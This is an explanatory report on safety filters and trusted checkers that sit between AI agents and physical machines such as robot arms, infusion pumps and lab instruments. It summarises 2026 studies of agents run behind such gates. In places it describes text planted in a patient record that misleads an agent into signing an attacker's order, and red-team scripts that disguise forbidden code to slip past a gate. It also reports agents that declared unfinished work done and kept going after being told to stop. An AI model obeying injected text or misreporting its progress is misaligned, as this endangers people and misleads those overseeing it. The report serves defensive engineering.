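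*Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses how a filter that keeps a machine safe can also make it stop somewhere other than its goal or loop endlessly. For example, a robot whose goal lies directly behind a box may stop in front of the box and stay there.

### Keeping a robot away from a person

Factories use a related rule, called speed and separation monitoring, to keep robot arms from touching people. The technical specification ISO/TS 15066 long recommended it. Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 incorporated the specification and made its methods mandatory.

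The rule sets a protective separation distance, which *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* gives as

S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.

S_h is how far the person can move before the robot has stopped. S_r is how far the robot moves before it starts to brake, and S_s is how far it moves while braking. C is an allowance for how far someone can reach into the monitored area before the sensor reacts. Z_d and Z_r cover errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

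Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, used a reaction time of 0.15 seconds, braking at 2.5 m/s², a walking speed of 1.6 m/s and a C of 0.25 m. With these values, a robot moving towards a person at 1 m/s takes 0.15 + 1/2.5 = 0.55 seconds to stop. Leaving out the measurement errors:

S_p = (1.6 × 0.55) + (1 × 0.15) + 1²/(2 × 2.5) + 0.25 = 0.88 + 0.15 + 0.20 + 0.25 = 1.48 m.

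The person's own walking accounts for well over half of the distance. The same formula, solved for speed, limits the robot's approach to 0.56 m/s when the person is 1 m away and requires it to stand still at 0.49 m.

Some installations use a simpler version. In *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026), a laser scanner monitors an outer warning field and an inner protective field. The robot slows in proportion to distance once a person enters the warning field, and it stops when they reach the protective field. This is the same barrier rule the cart uses, where d is the edge of the protective field and α is the normal speed divided by the width of the zone where the robot slows.

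The standard speed limit makes a robot slow when people are often nearby. Parma and colleagues simulated a UR10e robot arm for 15,000 seconds alongside recorded human movements. Under the standard limit, the arm averaged 15 per cent of its planned speed and completed 41 laps of its task, reaching every waypoint. With a barrier function that uses the person's measured acceleration to predict the smallest separation during an emergency stop, it completed 789 laps and reached 93 per cent of its waypoints. A version that let the arm swerve freely completed 994 laps, but the arm reached only 63 per cent of the waypoints and strayed into the worker's space.

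### When an assumption is false

The guarantees above hold only if the gate has accurate information about the situation and a correct model, acts within a known time, and can find at least one safe command.

If the cart's sensor reads 15 cm too long, the filter brings the cart to rest at a reading of 0.2 m, when the true distance is 5 cm. An error of more than 20 cm would cause a collision even if the filter worked as designed. Designers can allow for a known maximum error by adding it to d, as the separation formula does with Z_d and Z_r, but this doesn't help if the sensor misses an object altogether.

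A longer delay also increases the stopping distance. If the cart's computer is busy and the delay grows from 0.1 to 0.3 seconds, the stopping distance at full speed grows from 0.525 to 0.825 m. For this reason, *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* stresses that the calculation must use the longest time the software can take rather than the average. This matters for neural networks that detect people in camera images.

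Sometimes nobody can state the longest stopping time with confidence. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) considers a light curtain, a row of beams that stops a machine when someone blocks a beam. The standard for placing it, ISO 13855, gives the distance as S = KT + C, where K is 1.6 m/s for a walking person and T is the total stopping time, so each extra tenth of a second adds 16 cm. A humanoid's stopping time depends on where it is in its stride and on the program that keeps it balanced, which no one has certified. The paper therefore bases its distance on the longest stopping time measured and doesn't call that distance certified.

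The model can be wrong about the machine or its surroundings. A heavily loaded cart that brakes at 2 m/s² instead of 3 needs 0.71 m to stop. The cart's barrier function treats the obstacle as fixed, but a person walking towards the cart at 1.6 m/s crosses the 0.3 m of spare distance in under 0.2 seconds, even if the cart stands still. A filter can include the obstacle's motion in h, but only up to the speed that the cart's sensors can follow and its motors can match.

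There may also be no safe command left. If the cart is at full speed and someone steps out 0.4 m in front of it, braking won't prevent the collision, and the quadratic program has no solution. In *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) show how to check in advance where safety rules and actuator limits will conflict for machines with simple linear dynamics. Some of those conflicts remain whatever value the designer chooses for α.

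The filter still has to output something when it can't find a safe command. Parma and colleagues' filter commands maximum braking. Even so, in a test with live tracking of a person, their robot arm was sometimes still moving towards the person after the calculated separation had dropped below the minimum, because it couldn't reverse quickly enough. They suggest a larger C. The research system in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) takes a riskier approach. When the program has no solution, the robot carries out the AI's original command and the software logs the event, so the arm has no protection in these situations.

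### Tests on learned robot policies

A learned policy is a neural network that controls a robot directly, usually after training on recorded demonstrations. Many recent ones are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In *VLSA*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) were the first to put a barrier-function filter on such a model. A second AI model names the most dangerous object, a detector finds it in the camera images, and the software encloses it in an ellipsoid. The filter then keeps the robot's gripper out of that ellipsoid. They also built SafeLIBERO, a simulated test with 1,600 episodes in which an everyday object stands near the target or in the arm's path.

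Later filters covered more of the robot. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) used a three-dimensional map of all obstacles to protect the whole arm and whatever it was holding. Agarwal protected the gripper, wrist and forearm, and tested six conditions. In five of them, the object moved at 50 mm/s. All three projects filtered the same policy, π0.5.

Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, used an approach closer to Simplex. Their policies output a short sequence of movements at a time. A filter turns the sequence into a path and, many times a second, checks that the robot could still stop on this path before a person could reach it, or before a contact could exceed a set energy. If the check fails, the robot brakes along the last stopping path that passed. They tested the filter on a real arm that sorted blocks beside a person,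 took blocks from a hand and brought a fork to a mouth, usually on a printed face.

| Test | Episodes with a collision or violation, unfiltered → filtered | Tasks completed, unfiltered → filtered |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, simulation | 82.9% → 31.1% | 57.8% → 67.5% |
| Wilkinson and colleagues, simulation | 76.9% → 8.8% | 49.1% → 55.5% |
| Agarwal, simulation, mostly moving objects | 65.6% → 27.3% | 62.9% → 61.4% |
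| Römer and colleagues, real arm | 100% → 0% | 79% → 80% |

The rows aren't directly comparable, because each project counted collisions differently. Agarwal counted any episode in which the object shifted by more than 1 mm. When only episodes with recorded contact between robot and object are counted, the rates were 53.9 per cent without the filter and 13.2 per cent with it. But all four filters clearly reduced the danger, and none required retraining the policy.

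Hu and colleagues prove that their filter prevents the gripper from hitting the obstacle, yet nearly a third of their episodes had a collision. The proof assumes that the software has identified the right object and enclosed all of it. Hu and colleagues attribute the collisions mainly to failures to do this, and also to parts of the arm that the filter didn't cover. Agarwal's measurements suggest that better perception would solve only part of the problem. In the condition where the object moved furthest, the policy collided in 46.0 per cent of episodes without a filter and 22.4 per cent with one. Giving the filter the object's exact shape and motion, which is possible only in simulation, reduced this to 18.4 per cent. The remaining collisions must have other causes. Agarwal's filter doesn't cover the elbow or upper arm, predicts the motion of the arm's links only approximately, and ignores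 the object's speed between updates.

When Wilkinson and colleagues left the held object out of their filter, the share of episodes without a collision fell from 91.2 to 76.7 per cent. A filter can also guard the wrong object without the error showing up in the averages. In 6 of 624 episodes, the AI that named the hazard in Agarwal's system gave a plausible but wrong name, so the filter protected a different object.

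Task completion is harder to interpret. Filtering raised it in two of the tests because an unfiltered robot often knocks something over and then can't finish. But a filter can also push the robot into positions absent from the policy's training data, where the policy behaves erratically. Römer and colleagues compared their braking method with a barrier function on the block-sorting task, and the robot finished 80 per cent of attempts with braking but only 43 per cent with the barrier function. In simulation, it finished about 70 per cent with braking and 4 per cent with the barrier function. Braking on the intended path keeps the robot in familiar positions and changes only the timing. The robot can still finish because people move out of the way, but a box left on the path would hold it up indefinitely. Römer and colleagues leave fixed obstacles to future work.

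Preventing more collisions doesn't always mean completing more tasks. Wilkinson and colleagues reran Hu's filter under their own rules and found that it allowed about three times as many collisions as theirs. Yet the share of tasks completed without a collision was similar, at 54.4 per cent for Hu's filter and 52.1 per cent for theirs. In scenes that varied the object to be picked up, their filter reduced task completion from 49.5 to 39.0 per cent. Some tasks failed because the policy kept reaching for an object that the filter wouldn't let it touch.

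There is still little evidence from real robots for barrier functions. On a small physical arm, Agarwal recorded contact with the hazard in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. The arm completed 11 placements with the filter and 13 without it. Wilkinson and colleagues showed a larger arm completing two pick-and-place tasks while a person and a ball repeatedly got in its way.

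These filters also intervene far more often than a conventional safety function. Agarwal's filter corrected about a quarter of all control steps, at a nominal 20 steps a second. Most of those corrections probably prevented no accident, but their rate is still far above the one demand a year that the low-demand figures in IEC 61508 are based on.

All of these filters enforce a distance or a contact energy, which a designer can write as a formula. Spilling is harder to define that way, so some researchers train a neural network to recognise it and build the filter from that. In an example from *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025), a robot spills the contents of an open bag when it picks the bag up. A learned filter prevents the spill, but it also stops the robot from lifting the bag. The paper attributes such problems partly to training on a plain safe-or-unsafe label,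 because the filter then cannot distinguish better commands from worse ones until the last moment.

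## What do trusted execution and signed commands add?

A speed limit or a barrier function is useless if another program on the same computer can rewrite it or bypass it to reach the motor. A trusted execution environment (TEE) guards against both. It is a part of the processor that hardware isolates, so other software on the device can't read or alter what runs there. Signed commands guard against commands that come from the wrong sender or are changed on their way to the gate.

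### How a TEE can take charge of a motor

ARM TrustZone, a trusted execution environment (TEE) built into many phone processors and microcontrollers, gives the processor a secure state and a non-secure one. Linux, the AI agent's software and the ordinary control software run in the non-secure state, while a small amount of checking code runs in the secure state.

A processor controls a motor through a few memory addresses, and software changes the motor's speed by writing a number to one of them. *CyFence* (Longari, Pozone and colleagues, 2025) explains that TrustZone can deny the non-secure state access to such addresses. On the infusion pump, the agent's program would then have to call a function on the secure side and pass it the requested rate of 30 millilitres an hour. The function writes the speed to the motor's address only if the rate is within the hard limit. The hardware blocks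 any attempt by the agent's program to write there directly. Administrator rights on Linux make no difference, because Linux doesn't control the boundary between the secure and non-secure sides.

Programs can enter the secure side only at listed points, so an attacker can't jump into the middle of the function and skip the comparison. On small controllers the secure side can also switch off interrupts, as *SMARM+* (2026) describes, so that ordinary software can't run partway through a check.

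The designer still has to decide what to put on the secure side. Longari and colleagues keep the main controller out of it, because complex code is harder to verify and every update would give attackers a way in. They expect these concerns to matter most for controllers that use machine learning. Abela, Colombo and colleagues (2023), in *Runtime Verification for Trustworthy Computing*, warn that a TEE holding too much code becomes as exposed as the system around it. They also note that researchers have demonstrated attacks on the TEEs of Intel, AMD and ARM, where the two sides share the processor's internal circuits. A separate security chip avoids this sharing but takes longer to respond.

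### Secure boot and remote attestation

An attacker who can't alter the checker while it runs might replace the stored copy and restart the device. Secure boot guards against this. Permanent code in the chip checks the signature on the first program it loads, using a public key that is also stored permanently. That program checks the next one, and so on until the whole system is running. On a TrustZone controller, the secure side starts first, so it can close off the motor before any other software runs. But secure boot checks programs only as they load. Longari and colleagues note that an attacker can still exploit a memory bug in a correctly signed program later. An insider with access to the signing key could also sign a bad update.

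Remote attestation lets another computer find out what a device is running. The other computer sends a random number, and protected code on the device calculates a fingerprint of the device's memory, combines it with the random number and authenticates the result with a key that other software can't read. The random number prevents malware from replaying an old, clean answer. Malware may also try to move around the memory during the measurement. *SMARM+* concerns a method that measures the memory in a secret, shuffled order, so malware can't tell which part comes next. A hospital could use attestation to confirm that a pump still has its approved firmware and, in principle, that the agent is still the version the hospital tested. Checking the agent's version would be useful because a record of safe behaviour stops applying when the model changes. But a matching fingerprint only identifies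 the model, which can still make a bad decision.

### Two early command checkers

In 2019, Hasan and Sibin Mohan made an early attempt to put a trusted execution environment (TEE) between a control program and its motors. Their checker ran on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. They changed the part of Linux that communicates with the motors so that every command went to the TEE first. The TEE looked up whether the program was allowed to use that motor, then compared the command with a sensor reading.

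The test used a small rover that followed a line on the floor. The checker's three rules required the rover to steer right if it had drifted left, steer left if it had drifted right, and otherwise drive forward. When malicious code switched off one of the motors, the unprotected rover stopped following the line. With the checker on, the secure side replaced the false commands with the right ones, and the rover kept following the line.

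Those rules amount to a second copy of the controller. They work because line-following has one correct command at any moment. An AI agent that fetches different objects on request has many acceptable commands, so nobody could write out its rules in the same way. Hasan and Mohan translated the rules by hand from the manufacturer's code, so the rules also contain any errors in that code.

Another weakness is that the code that redirects commands to the secure side is part of Linux, and the threat model includes an attacker with full administrator rights. An attacker who can modify Linux can remove the redirection and send commands to the motor unchecked, unless the hardware also blocks Linux from accessing the motor's interface.

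Checking also added about 20 milliseconds to a control cycle on average and 43 in the worst case. Hasan considered this acceptable for controllers that run 15 times a second or slower, but the test used one command per cycle, and many machines send several. In their next design, Hasan and Mohan measured about 66 milliseconds for a switch between the two sides (*You Can't Always Check What You Wanted*, 2023). The rover sent four commands every 200 milliseconds, and checking all four took 261 milliseconds.

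Hasan and Mohan's solution was to check a random selection of commands, because if the checker always examined the same ones, an attacker would falsify the others. They treat the selection as a game between the designer and an attacker. The designer weights each command by importance, and the program calculates how often to check each possible combination, assuming that the attacker will respond in the most damaging way. In their tests, a syringe pump sent seven commands per cycle and the checker examined three, so there were 35 possible combinations.

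They ran 1,000 trials on each of four machines: the rover, a drone's flight controller, a robot arm and the syringe pump. All four missed their deadlines when the checker examined every command and met them when it examined no more than half. Selective checking also used 30 to 47 per cent less processor time, but on average it took one to three cycles longer to detect an attack. In the slowest 1 per cent of trials on the pump, the delay was at least eight cycles, or 2.4 seconds.

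Hasan and Mohan argue that machines can tolerate such delays because of their inertia. A drone, for example, doesn't drop to the ground the moment its propellers stop. The argument is weaker for the syringe pump, because any extra drug is already in the patient by the time the checker examines the command. Random checks also work better against a persistent attacker than against an AI that makes an occasional mistake. If the checker were equally likely to pick each of the seven pump commands, a single wrong command would have a 4 in 7 chance of going unchecked.

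The 2023 design assumes that the checker always recognises a bad command. It also sends commands that aren't selected for checking straight to the motor, so ordinary software must still have access to it, and an attacker who controlled that software could try to bypass the secure side. Hasan and Mohan suggest routing every command through the secure side in future, even if the code there examines only a few.

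### CyFence and the anti-lock brake

Longari and colleagues applied a faster check to an anti-lock brake, which adjusts the braking force so that the wheels slip slightly on the road without locking. Slip is zero when a wheel rolls freely and 1 when it locks, and the target here was 0.12.

A healthy controller brings the slip towards its target in a predictable way. CyFence, their design, calculates a band that narrows as time passes:

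bounds(t) = target ± e^(−ωξt)

where t is the time in seconds, and ω and ξ describe how quickly and smoothly the controller should settle. These values are known when the car is designed, so CyFence can store them on the secure side. The ordinary controller stays on the non-secure side. If the slip leaves the band, or if the controller misses its deadline, a second controller with no network connection takes over. This is close to the Simplex arrangement, with a TEE protecting the decision module.

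In a simulation, a car braked from 35 to 5 metres a second while an attacker changed the controller's target:

| Target slip | Distance without CyFence | Distance with CyFence | Time to detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 (no attack) | 62.87 m | 62.87 m | – |
| 0.1 | 63.63 m | 63.56 m | 0.88 s |
| 0.5 | 71.87 m | 64.20 m | 0.29 s |
| 0.9 | 90.68 m | 63.87 m | 0.18 s |

More severe attacks pushed the slip out of the band sooner. CyFence was slow to detect the change to 0.1, but that attack added less than a metre to the braking distance. An attacker who keeps the slip inside the band escapes detection. Longari and colleagues accept this because the brakes still work properly in that range.

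CyFence measured the overhead on a real circuit board. Each check took 27 microseconds when the program looked up the bounds in a stored table, and 502 when it calculated them. The brake controller runs every 5 milliseconds, so the checks used about 0.5 and 10 per cent of the available time. The paper calls both negligible, which understates the second. Switching between the trusted and untrusted sides of the processor accounted for only 12 microseconds. Hasan and Mohan had measured 2 milliseconds on a simulated chip of the same type, with different software. On a controller as fast as CyFence's, there is little reason to leave any command unchecked.

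CyFence trusts the sensor data that arrives over the car's internal network. It calculates the slip from the speeds of the wheel and the car, so if an attacker forged the wheel speed, CyFence would compare a false slip with the correct band. Longari and colleagues leave the security of that network to other measures.

The brake also has the advantage of a fixed target, so a different target is a sign of tampering. Most AI-controlled machines lack this advantage. For example, an agent that controls a patient's blood pressure changes the pump's target as part of its job. A check like CyFence could confirm that the pump was following the agent's target, but not that the target was right.

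### What a signature on a command proves

Suppose the pump accepts only signed orders. A nurse approves one on a terminal that holds a private key, and the terminal uses the key to calculate a signature from the full text of the order:

*Pump 12. Norepinephrine, 16 micrograms per millilitre. 30 millilitres an hour. Order 4071. Start before 14:05.*

The pump holds the matching public key, which can check signatures but can't create them. The pump carries out the order only if the signature matches the text, the pump number is its own, the order number is higher than the last one it accepted, and the deadline hasn't passed.

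If someone on the network changes 30 to 300, the signature no longer matches. The checksum on NVIDIA's decision packets can't protect against deliberate changes like this, because any program can calculate a new one. The order number lets the pump reject a recorded order that an intruder sends again after the nurse has lowered the rate. The deadline protects against delay. If a network fault holds the order back until 14:40, the patient's blood pressure may have recovered and the same dose could be too high. To enforce the deadline, the pump needs a reliable clock. Without one, it could issue a random number for the terminal to include in each order, and stop accepting that number after a short time.

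A trapped-ion physics experiment has applied a similar idea to AI agents, with a separate token for each call. This would be harder with the blood-pressure agent, which may adjust the rate every few minutes. A nurse who had to sign every change would probably soon stop reading them. The nurse could instead sign a range, such as any dose up to 10 micrograms a minute for the next four hours. That is practical, but the signature would no longer cover the particular dose the agent chooses.

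The oldest large-scale example of this kind of control is the permissive action link, a coded lock built into a nuclear weapon. The United States began fitting these locks to weapons stationed in Europe in the early 1960s, so that neither the troops guarding a weapon nor anyone who stole it could use it without a code held higher up the chain of command. Because the lock is in the weapon, an intruder who takes over the communications system still needs the code. In its basic form, the code is less specific than a signed order, since it unlocks the weapon without specifying how to use it.

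The lock doesn't check whether the decision to use the weapon is sound. In November 1979, data from a training exercise got into the US missile warning system by mistake, and its screens showed a large Soviet attack. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no sign of an attack. If a president had believed the screens and ordered a launch, the codes would still have been valid.

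An AI agent that holds a signing key can make the same kind of mistake. If text planted in a patient's record misleads the agent, it will sign the attacker's order with its own key, so the attacker doesn't need to steal the key. Storing the key in a TEE doesn't prevent this, because the agent is allowed to request signatures.

A hospital could limit the damage by giving the agent a key that works only for small changes and requiring a nurse's signature for anything larger. The nurse's terminal would need protection too, since malware could display 30 millilitres an hour while the nurse signs an order for 300. A trusted execution environment can control the screen as well as the key, so the nurse sees the exact order the terminal is about to sign. The nurse would still have to judge whether the dose is right for the patient.

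### Proving the checker correct

A bug in the checker could let a dangerous command through. If the checker is small, engineers can use formal verification, a computer-checked mathematical proof that a program has a stated property for every possible input. For the warehouse cart, the property could be that the program orders braking whenever the stopping distance, 0.1v + v²/6, is at least the distance to the obstacle. The proof would cover every speed and distance, including values so large that the arithmetic overflows, while testing would cover only selected ones.

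Such proofs used to be very expensive. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system, whose 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof to verify. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected AI to make such proofs much cheaper. Language models make mistakes, but a small verified program can reject any invalid proof and make the model try again.

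That prediction is starting to come true. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude, its model, proved security properties of the compiled code in 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. In *Lean Squad*, Syme (2026) automated most of the verification process for three software projects. The system produced more than 1,200 computer-checked theorems and found bugs in a drone autopilot, whose code is closer to what a gate would run.

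The results in Anthropic's report cover less than a gate needs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they show that programs exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, on inputs under 64 megabytes. A gate that approved every command could meet the same standard. To prove a gate correct, somebody has to specify which commands it may let through.

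The proof also can't correct a false assumption in the property. If a heavy load means the cart brakes at 2 m/s² instead of 3, the proof is still valid but the cart stops too late. A proof about the checker's code also wouldn't normally cover the attacks that Abela and colleagues describe, which work through the processor's circuits. Anthropic's proofs, for example, apply to a model of the processor and of Linux. If proofs took less work to produce, it would therefore be easier to trust a gate's program, but the measurements, the hardware and the choice of rule would still need other evidence.

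### When the cryptography ages

In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that both companies' researchers had independently found flaws in some of the cryptography that secures the internet. The flaws are mathematical, so they were already there when engineers adopted the algorithms. The companies say there is no immediate threat to the public and that the newer US post-quantum standards, designed to resist quantum computers, are unaffected. They don't name the affected algorithms, so manufacturers can't tell from the statement whether the signatures in their machines are at risk.

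A factory robot or an infusion pump can stay in use for ten years or more. An attacker who learned to forge the signatures it relies on could send it false orders and install false firmware that passed secure boot. Attestation could fail too, if it used the same algorithm. Safety engineers would call this a common-cause failure. A circuit that caps the motor's current doesn't depend on cryptography and would keep working, which is a good reason to keep one underneath the signed commands.

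Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. If a device's boot key and algorithm are fixed in the chip, its manufacturer can make that change only by replacing the chip. A device that can be updated will normally check the update with the old algorithm, so the owner has to install it before attackers can forge that algorithm's signatures. Being able to update the secure side is also a risk, and Longari and colleagues gave it as one reason for keeping the main controller out of the TEE.

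The new signatures are also much larger. ML-DSA, one of the post-quantum standards, needs at least 2,420 bytes for a signature, compared with 64 for a common older type. A message on a traditional car network carries 8 bytes, so one signature would take 303 messages instead of 8. At a typical speed of 500 kilobits a second, sending them would take more than 60 milliseconds, too long for a brake controller that runs every 5 milliseconds. Fast control loops would need shorter codes based on a shared secret key, with full signatures reserved for firmware and occasional commands such as a new dose limit.

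## What happened when AI agents were put behind such checks?

Four research groups published results on such checks in 2026. One let an agent write control programs for an ion trap, another let an agent run a machine that coats X-ray mirrors, a third tested limits on an X-ray instrument's motors in simulation, and a fourth had an agent run measurements on a chemistry instrument. The checks reliably enforced the rules they had. Most of the problems came from situations no rule covered and from agents that didn't know what the machine had done.

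### A token for every call

An ion trap uses electric fields to hold charged atoms in a vacuum, where physicists control them with lasers. The equipment needs constant recalibration. *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Duke University gave this work to an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8. The agent writes its own programs instead of choosing from ready-made routines, so nobody can list all its possible commands in advance.

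The gate is a program between the agent and the laboratory's control server. It forwards a call only if the call has a token, which is a permission tied to the call's exact contents. For a script, the gate can issue a single-use token itself after two checks. It first scans the code for forbidden constructs, such as instructions that would start other programs. It then runs the script on a separate computer, where software models stand in for the lasers and other devices. The simulation records every operation the script would perform, and the gate compares each frequency, amplitude, voltage and pulse with the operator's limits for each device, blocking the script if any value is over a limit.

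A person has to issue the token for actions that could cause irreversible damage, and for instruments that the simulator doesn't cover. The gate rejects any script that operates the valve that lets oxygen into the chamber. The oven that supplies atoms to the trap has its own power supply, and the agent isn't connected to it.

Behind this gate, the agent built a sequence of five calibration steps, each from a short request. Four needed no advice from the operator. For the other step, which cools the ions with a laser, the operator asked for more measurements and a faster sequence, which the agent shortened from about 80 to 19 milliseconds. The ions ended up close to the lowest energy of motion that quantum physics allows.

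The next task was harder. Mains electricity produces a magnetic field that varies 60 times a second and disturbs the ion's quantum state. The agent measured this field and programmed a waveform generator to cancel it, which extended the signal's lifetime from about 180 microseconds to about 1,480. But the operator had to intervene repeatedly, because the agent kept adjusting the same two settings after this had stopped helping, and several times declared the job finished too early. When Wang and colleagues asked the same model the relevant questions in a fresh session, it answered them correctly. The gate didn't block these mistakes, since a poor choice of settings doesn't endanger the hardware.

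Wang and colleagues designed the gate to guard against an agent that makes mistakes or is misled by text in a log or error message. They then attacked it as a hostile agent might, to find the limits of its protection. They ran these attacks on a second system, at the University of Maryland, which had live control electronics but no trapped ions. The attacks included 1,932 scripts and about 250 tests of the gate's internal interfaces.

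The scripts included 631 realistic calibrations, and the gate approved them all, although a gate that wrongly refused one legitimate script in 200 would still do so about 4 per cent of the time. None of the 631 branched on a measurement. The gate can't fully check scripts that do, because the simulated light detector always reports zero photons, so each script follows only one of its possible paths. Ten yes-or-no measurements in a row would give 1,024 paths. The gate therefore rejects such scripts when it recognises them. The calibrations at Duke didn't need them, but a laboratory that corrects errors in the middle of an experiment would run into many refusals.

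The gate blocked every straightforward command that exceeded a limit, even when the excess built up gradually over a loop. None of the tests managed to reuse a single-use token or forge the log. A script that disguises a forbidden operation can, however, get past the code screen. Wang and colleagues list what the gate leaves to others:

| Not covered by the gate | Status | What has to cover it |
|---|---|---|
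| Devices the operator hasn't listed | By design | The operator's configuration |
| Settings left over from an earlier run | By design | The review of the earlier script, or the operator who chose the setting |
| Wrong or missing limits | By design | The operator's configuration |
| Scripts approved before the operator tightened a limit | By design | The operator, who has to cancel the old approval by hand |
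| Forbidden code that the screen doesn't recognise | Open gap | A stricter screen |
| Device features missing from the simulator | Open gap | A more complete simulator |
| A separate software route that skips the review | Open gap | A planned repair |

The entry on unlisted devices appears to conflict with another part of the paper. The list says that unlisted channels pass, but elsewhere the paper describes the gate as blocking a script that uses an unlisted device and referring it to a person. Anyone copying the design would need to determine which is true of their own installation. The entry on limits also covers combinations of channels. If two laser channels may each deliver 80 milliwatts, together they can put 160 milliwatts on the same spot, and the gate will catch this only if the operator has also written a rule for the sum.

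Wang and colleagues plan to replace the list of forbidden constructs with a list of permitted ones, so that any mistake the check makes on unfamiliar code is to refuse it wrongly rather than approve it wrongly. They have not yet run the system unattended for a long period, tried other models, or compared the agent's calibrations with the laboratory's own.

### A valid recipe for a bad mirror

The agent in *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* had less freedom. It wrote recipes, lists of steps in the coating machine's language, for mirrors made of 30 pairs of ruthenium and carbon layers. The thickness of one pair, called the period, determines which X-rays the mirror reflects at a given angle. The target period was 6.85 nanometres. The machine knocks atoms off a block of material and onto a glass plate while a shutter is open, so a layer's thickness depends on the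 deposition rate and how long the shutter stays open.

A programmable logic controller (PLC) ran the vacuum system. The workstation that received the agent's recipes could read the vacuum system's state but not command it. The agent's software offered 17 tools: 12 for reading information, 4 for checking, uploading, starting and aborting recipes, and 1 for commanding devices directly. The agent's key covered all but the last. The control software checked each call against the key, and its interlocks applied equally to the agent and to people at the operator panels. The agent also could not change the measurements used to judge whether a mirror was good enough, because people entered those in the laboratory's notebook.

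The first attempt in the real chamber, by an agent based on Claude Opus 5, deposited nothing. Claude Fable 5.1 then took over and produced four mirrors for scoring. The researchers had decided beforehand that an error of up to 3 per cent in the period would count as a success.

| Mirror | Carbon time per layer | Ruthenium time per layer | Period | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 133.43 s | 31.26 s | 8.254 nm | 20.5% |
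| 2 | 133.43 s | 31.26 s | 8.191 nm | 19.6% |
| 3 | 103.55 s | 37.29 s | 6.695 nm | 2.26% |
| 4 | 103.0 s | 43.3 s | 6.796 nm | 0.79% |

The recipe for the first two mirrors passed every check, and the machine carried out every step, but the recipe failed because the carbon rate in the laboratory's records was wrong for this run. At the recorded 0.0403 nanometres a second, 133.43 seconds should have given 5.377 nanometres of carbon. The real rate was about 0.053, so the layers came out at about 7.0. The correct shutter time was about 103 seconds, but an interlock could have rejected 133 only if it had been given the true deposition rate, which nobody knew until they had measured a mirror.

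The researchers gave the agent the measurements from both mirrors. It fitted a model in which the first 6.07 seconds of each layer deposit nothing, and estimated the carbon rate after that at 0.05516 nanometres a second. The new time was therefore

t = 5.377/0.05516 + 6.07 ≈ 103.55 s.

The next mirror passed, and a second correction, mainly to the ruthenium time, reduced the error to 0.79 per cent. The gate had approved the bad recipe as well as the good ones, so this improvement is evidence for measuring the product and feeding the result back to the agent, not for the gate.

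Other mistakes got past the checks. The machine once completed a run on an empty holder because the operator had forgotten the glass and no sensor checked for it. In all four mirrors, the ruthenium base layer measured about 13 nanometres instead of the intended 19.7. The agent had calculated the layer's deposition time from the old rate and kept that time even after measurements pointed to a problem. Before the chamber runs, a researcher found that the machine's configuration had the labels for the argon and nitrogen valves swapped. A recipe that followed the labels would have opened the wrong valve without breaking any rule.

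Cai, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments*, found a similar gap between operating an instrument and getting the science right. They tested ten agent configurations on 37 physics tasks with virtual instruments. The agents met 70 to 83 per cent of the criteria for taking measurements, but only 28 to 46 per cent of those for analysing them. These models were older than those in the mirror study, and the strongest scored about 80 per cent on analysis when they were given clean data and didn't have to take the measurements themselves. Even so, an agent that sends only well-formed commands can reach the wrong conclusion and base its next command on it.

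### When "accepted" doesn't mean "done"

The mirror study also describes four hazards for any agent that operates hardware through software. One is that the control software confirmed a command as soon as it accepted the request. If an interlock then blocked the command, the refusal appeared only in the event log. The agent therefore has to read the device's state after every command to find out what happened.

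If the connection drops, the agent can't tell whether the machine carried out its last command, and sending the command again might toggle a valve twice. So after reconnecting, the software that links the agent to the machine automatically repeats only requests for information.

Failures can also be silent or slow. The control software accepted one wrongly formatted power-supply command, then discarded it without a log entry, so the sender would have believed the supply was on. An abort command returned immediately, although the shutdown took about 30 seconds, and a dialog box that needed a human response could delay it further.

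Finally, the information the agent reads may be out of date or ambiguous. Old alarms stay on the list until an operator clears them, and a disabled agent server looks the same as one the agent can't reach. In the failed first run, the power supplies were delivering no voltage, but their outdated readings hid this.

A gate's refusal can cause mistakes if the agent isn't told about it. On the infusion pump, an agent that took "accepted" to mean the rate had risen might conclude the drug wasn't working and ask for a much higher dose. The gate should therefore report what the pump is actually delivering, and the agent should check this before deciding what to do next.

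The mirror machine also lacked a proper safe state for some faults. When an error paused a recipe, the machine did not close any valves or stop the gas, because nobody had defined what it should do. Five runs paused like this at the same pressure setting, and each time the agent retried the step successfully.

The study lists 16 defects and attributes none of them to the agent, but that count excludes the agent's poor decisions and false statements. In one case, after the control software refused three uploads because it was in local mode, the agent kept checking for a change instead of stopping as instructed. Oleksiy Penkov, the first author, owns the company that sells the control software, but many of the defects are in the company's own products, so the account doesn't read like an advertisement.

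Nobody deliberately tried to defeat the permission system. The researchers planned to compare the agent's recipe with one written by a person in the same format, but they never made a mirror from the person's recipe. The results come from one pair of materials in one chamber.

### Rules in code and rules in a prompt

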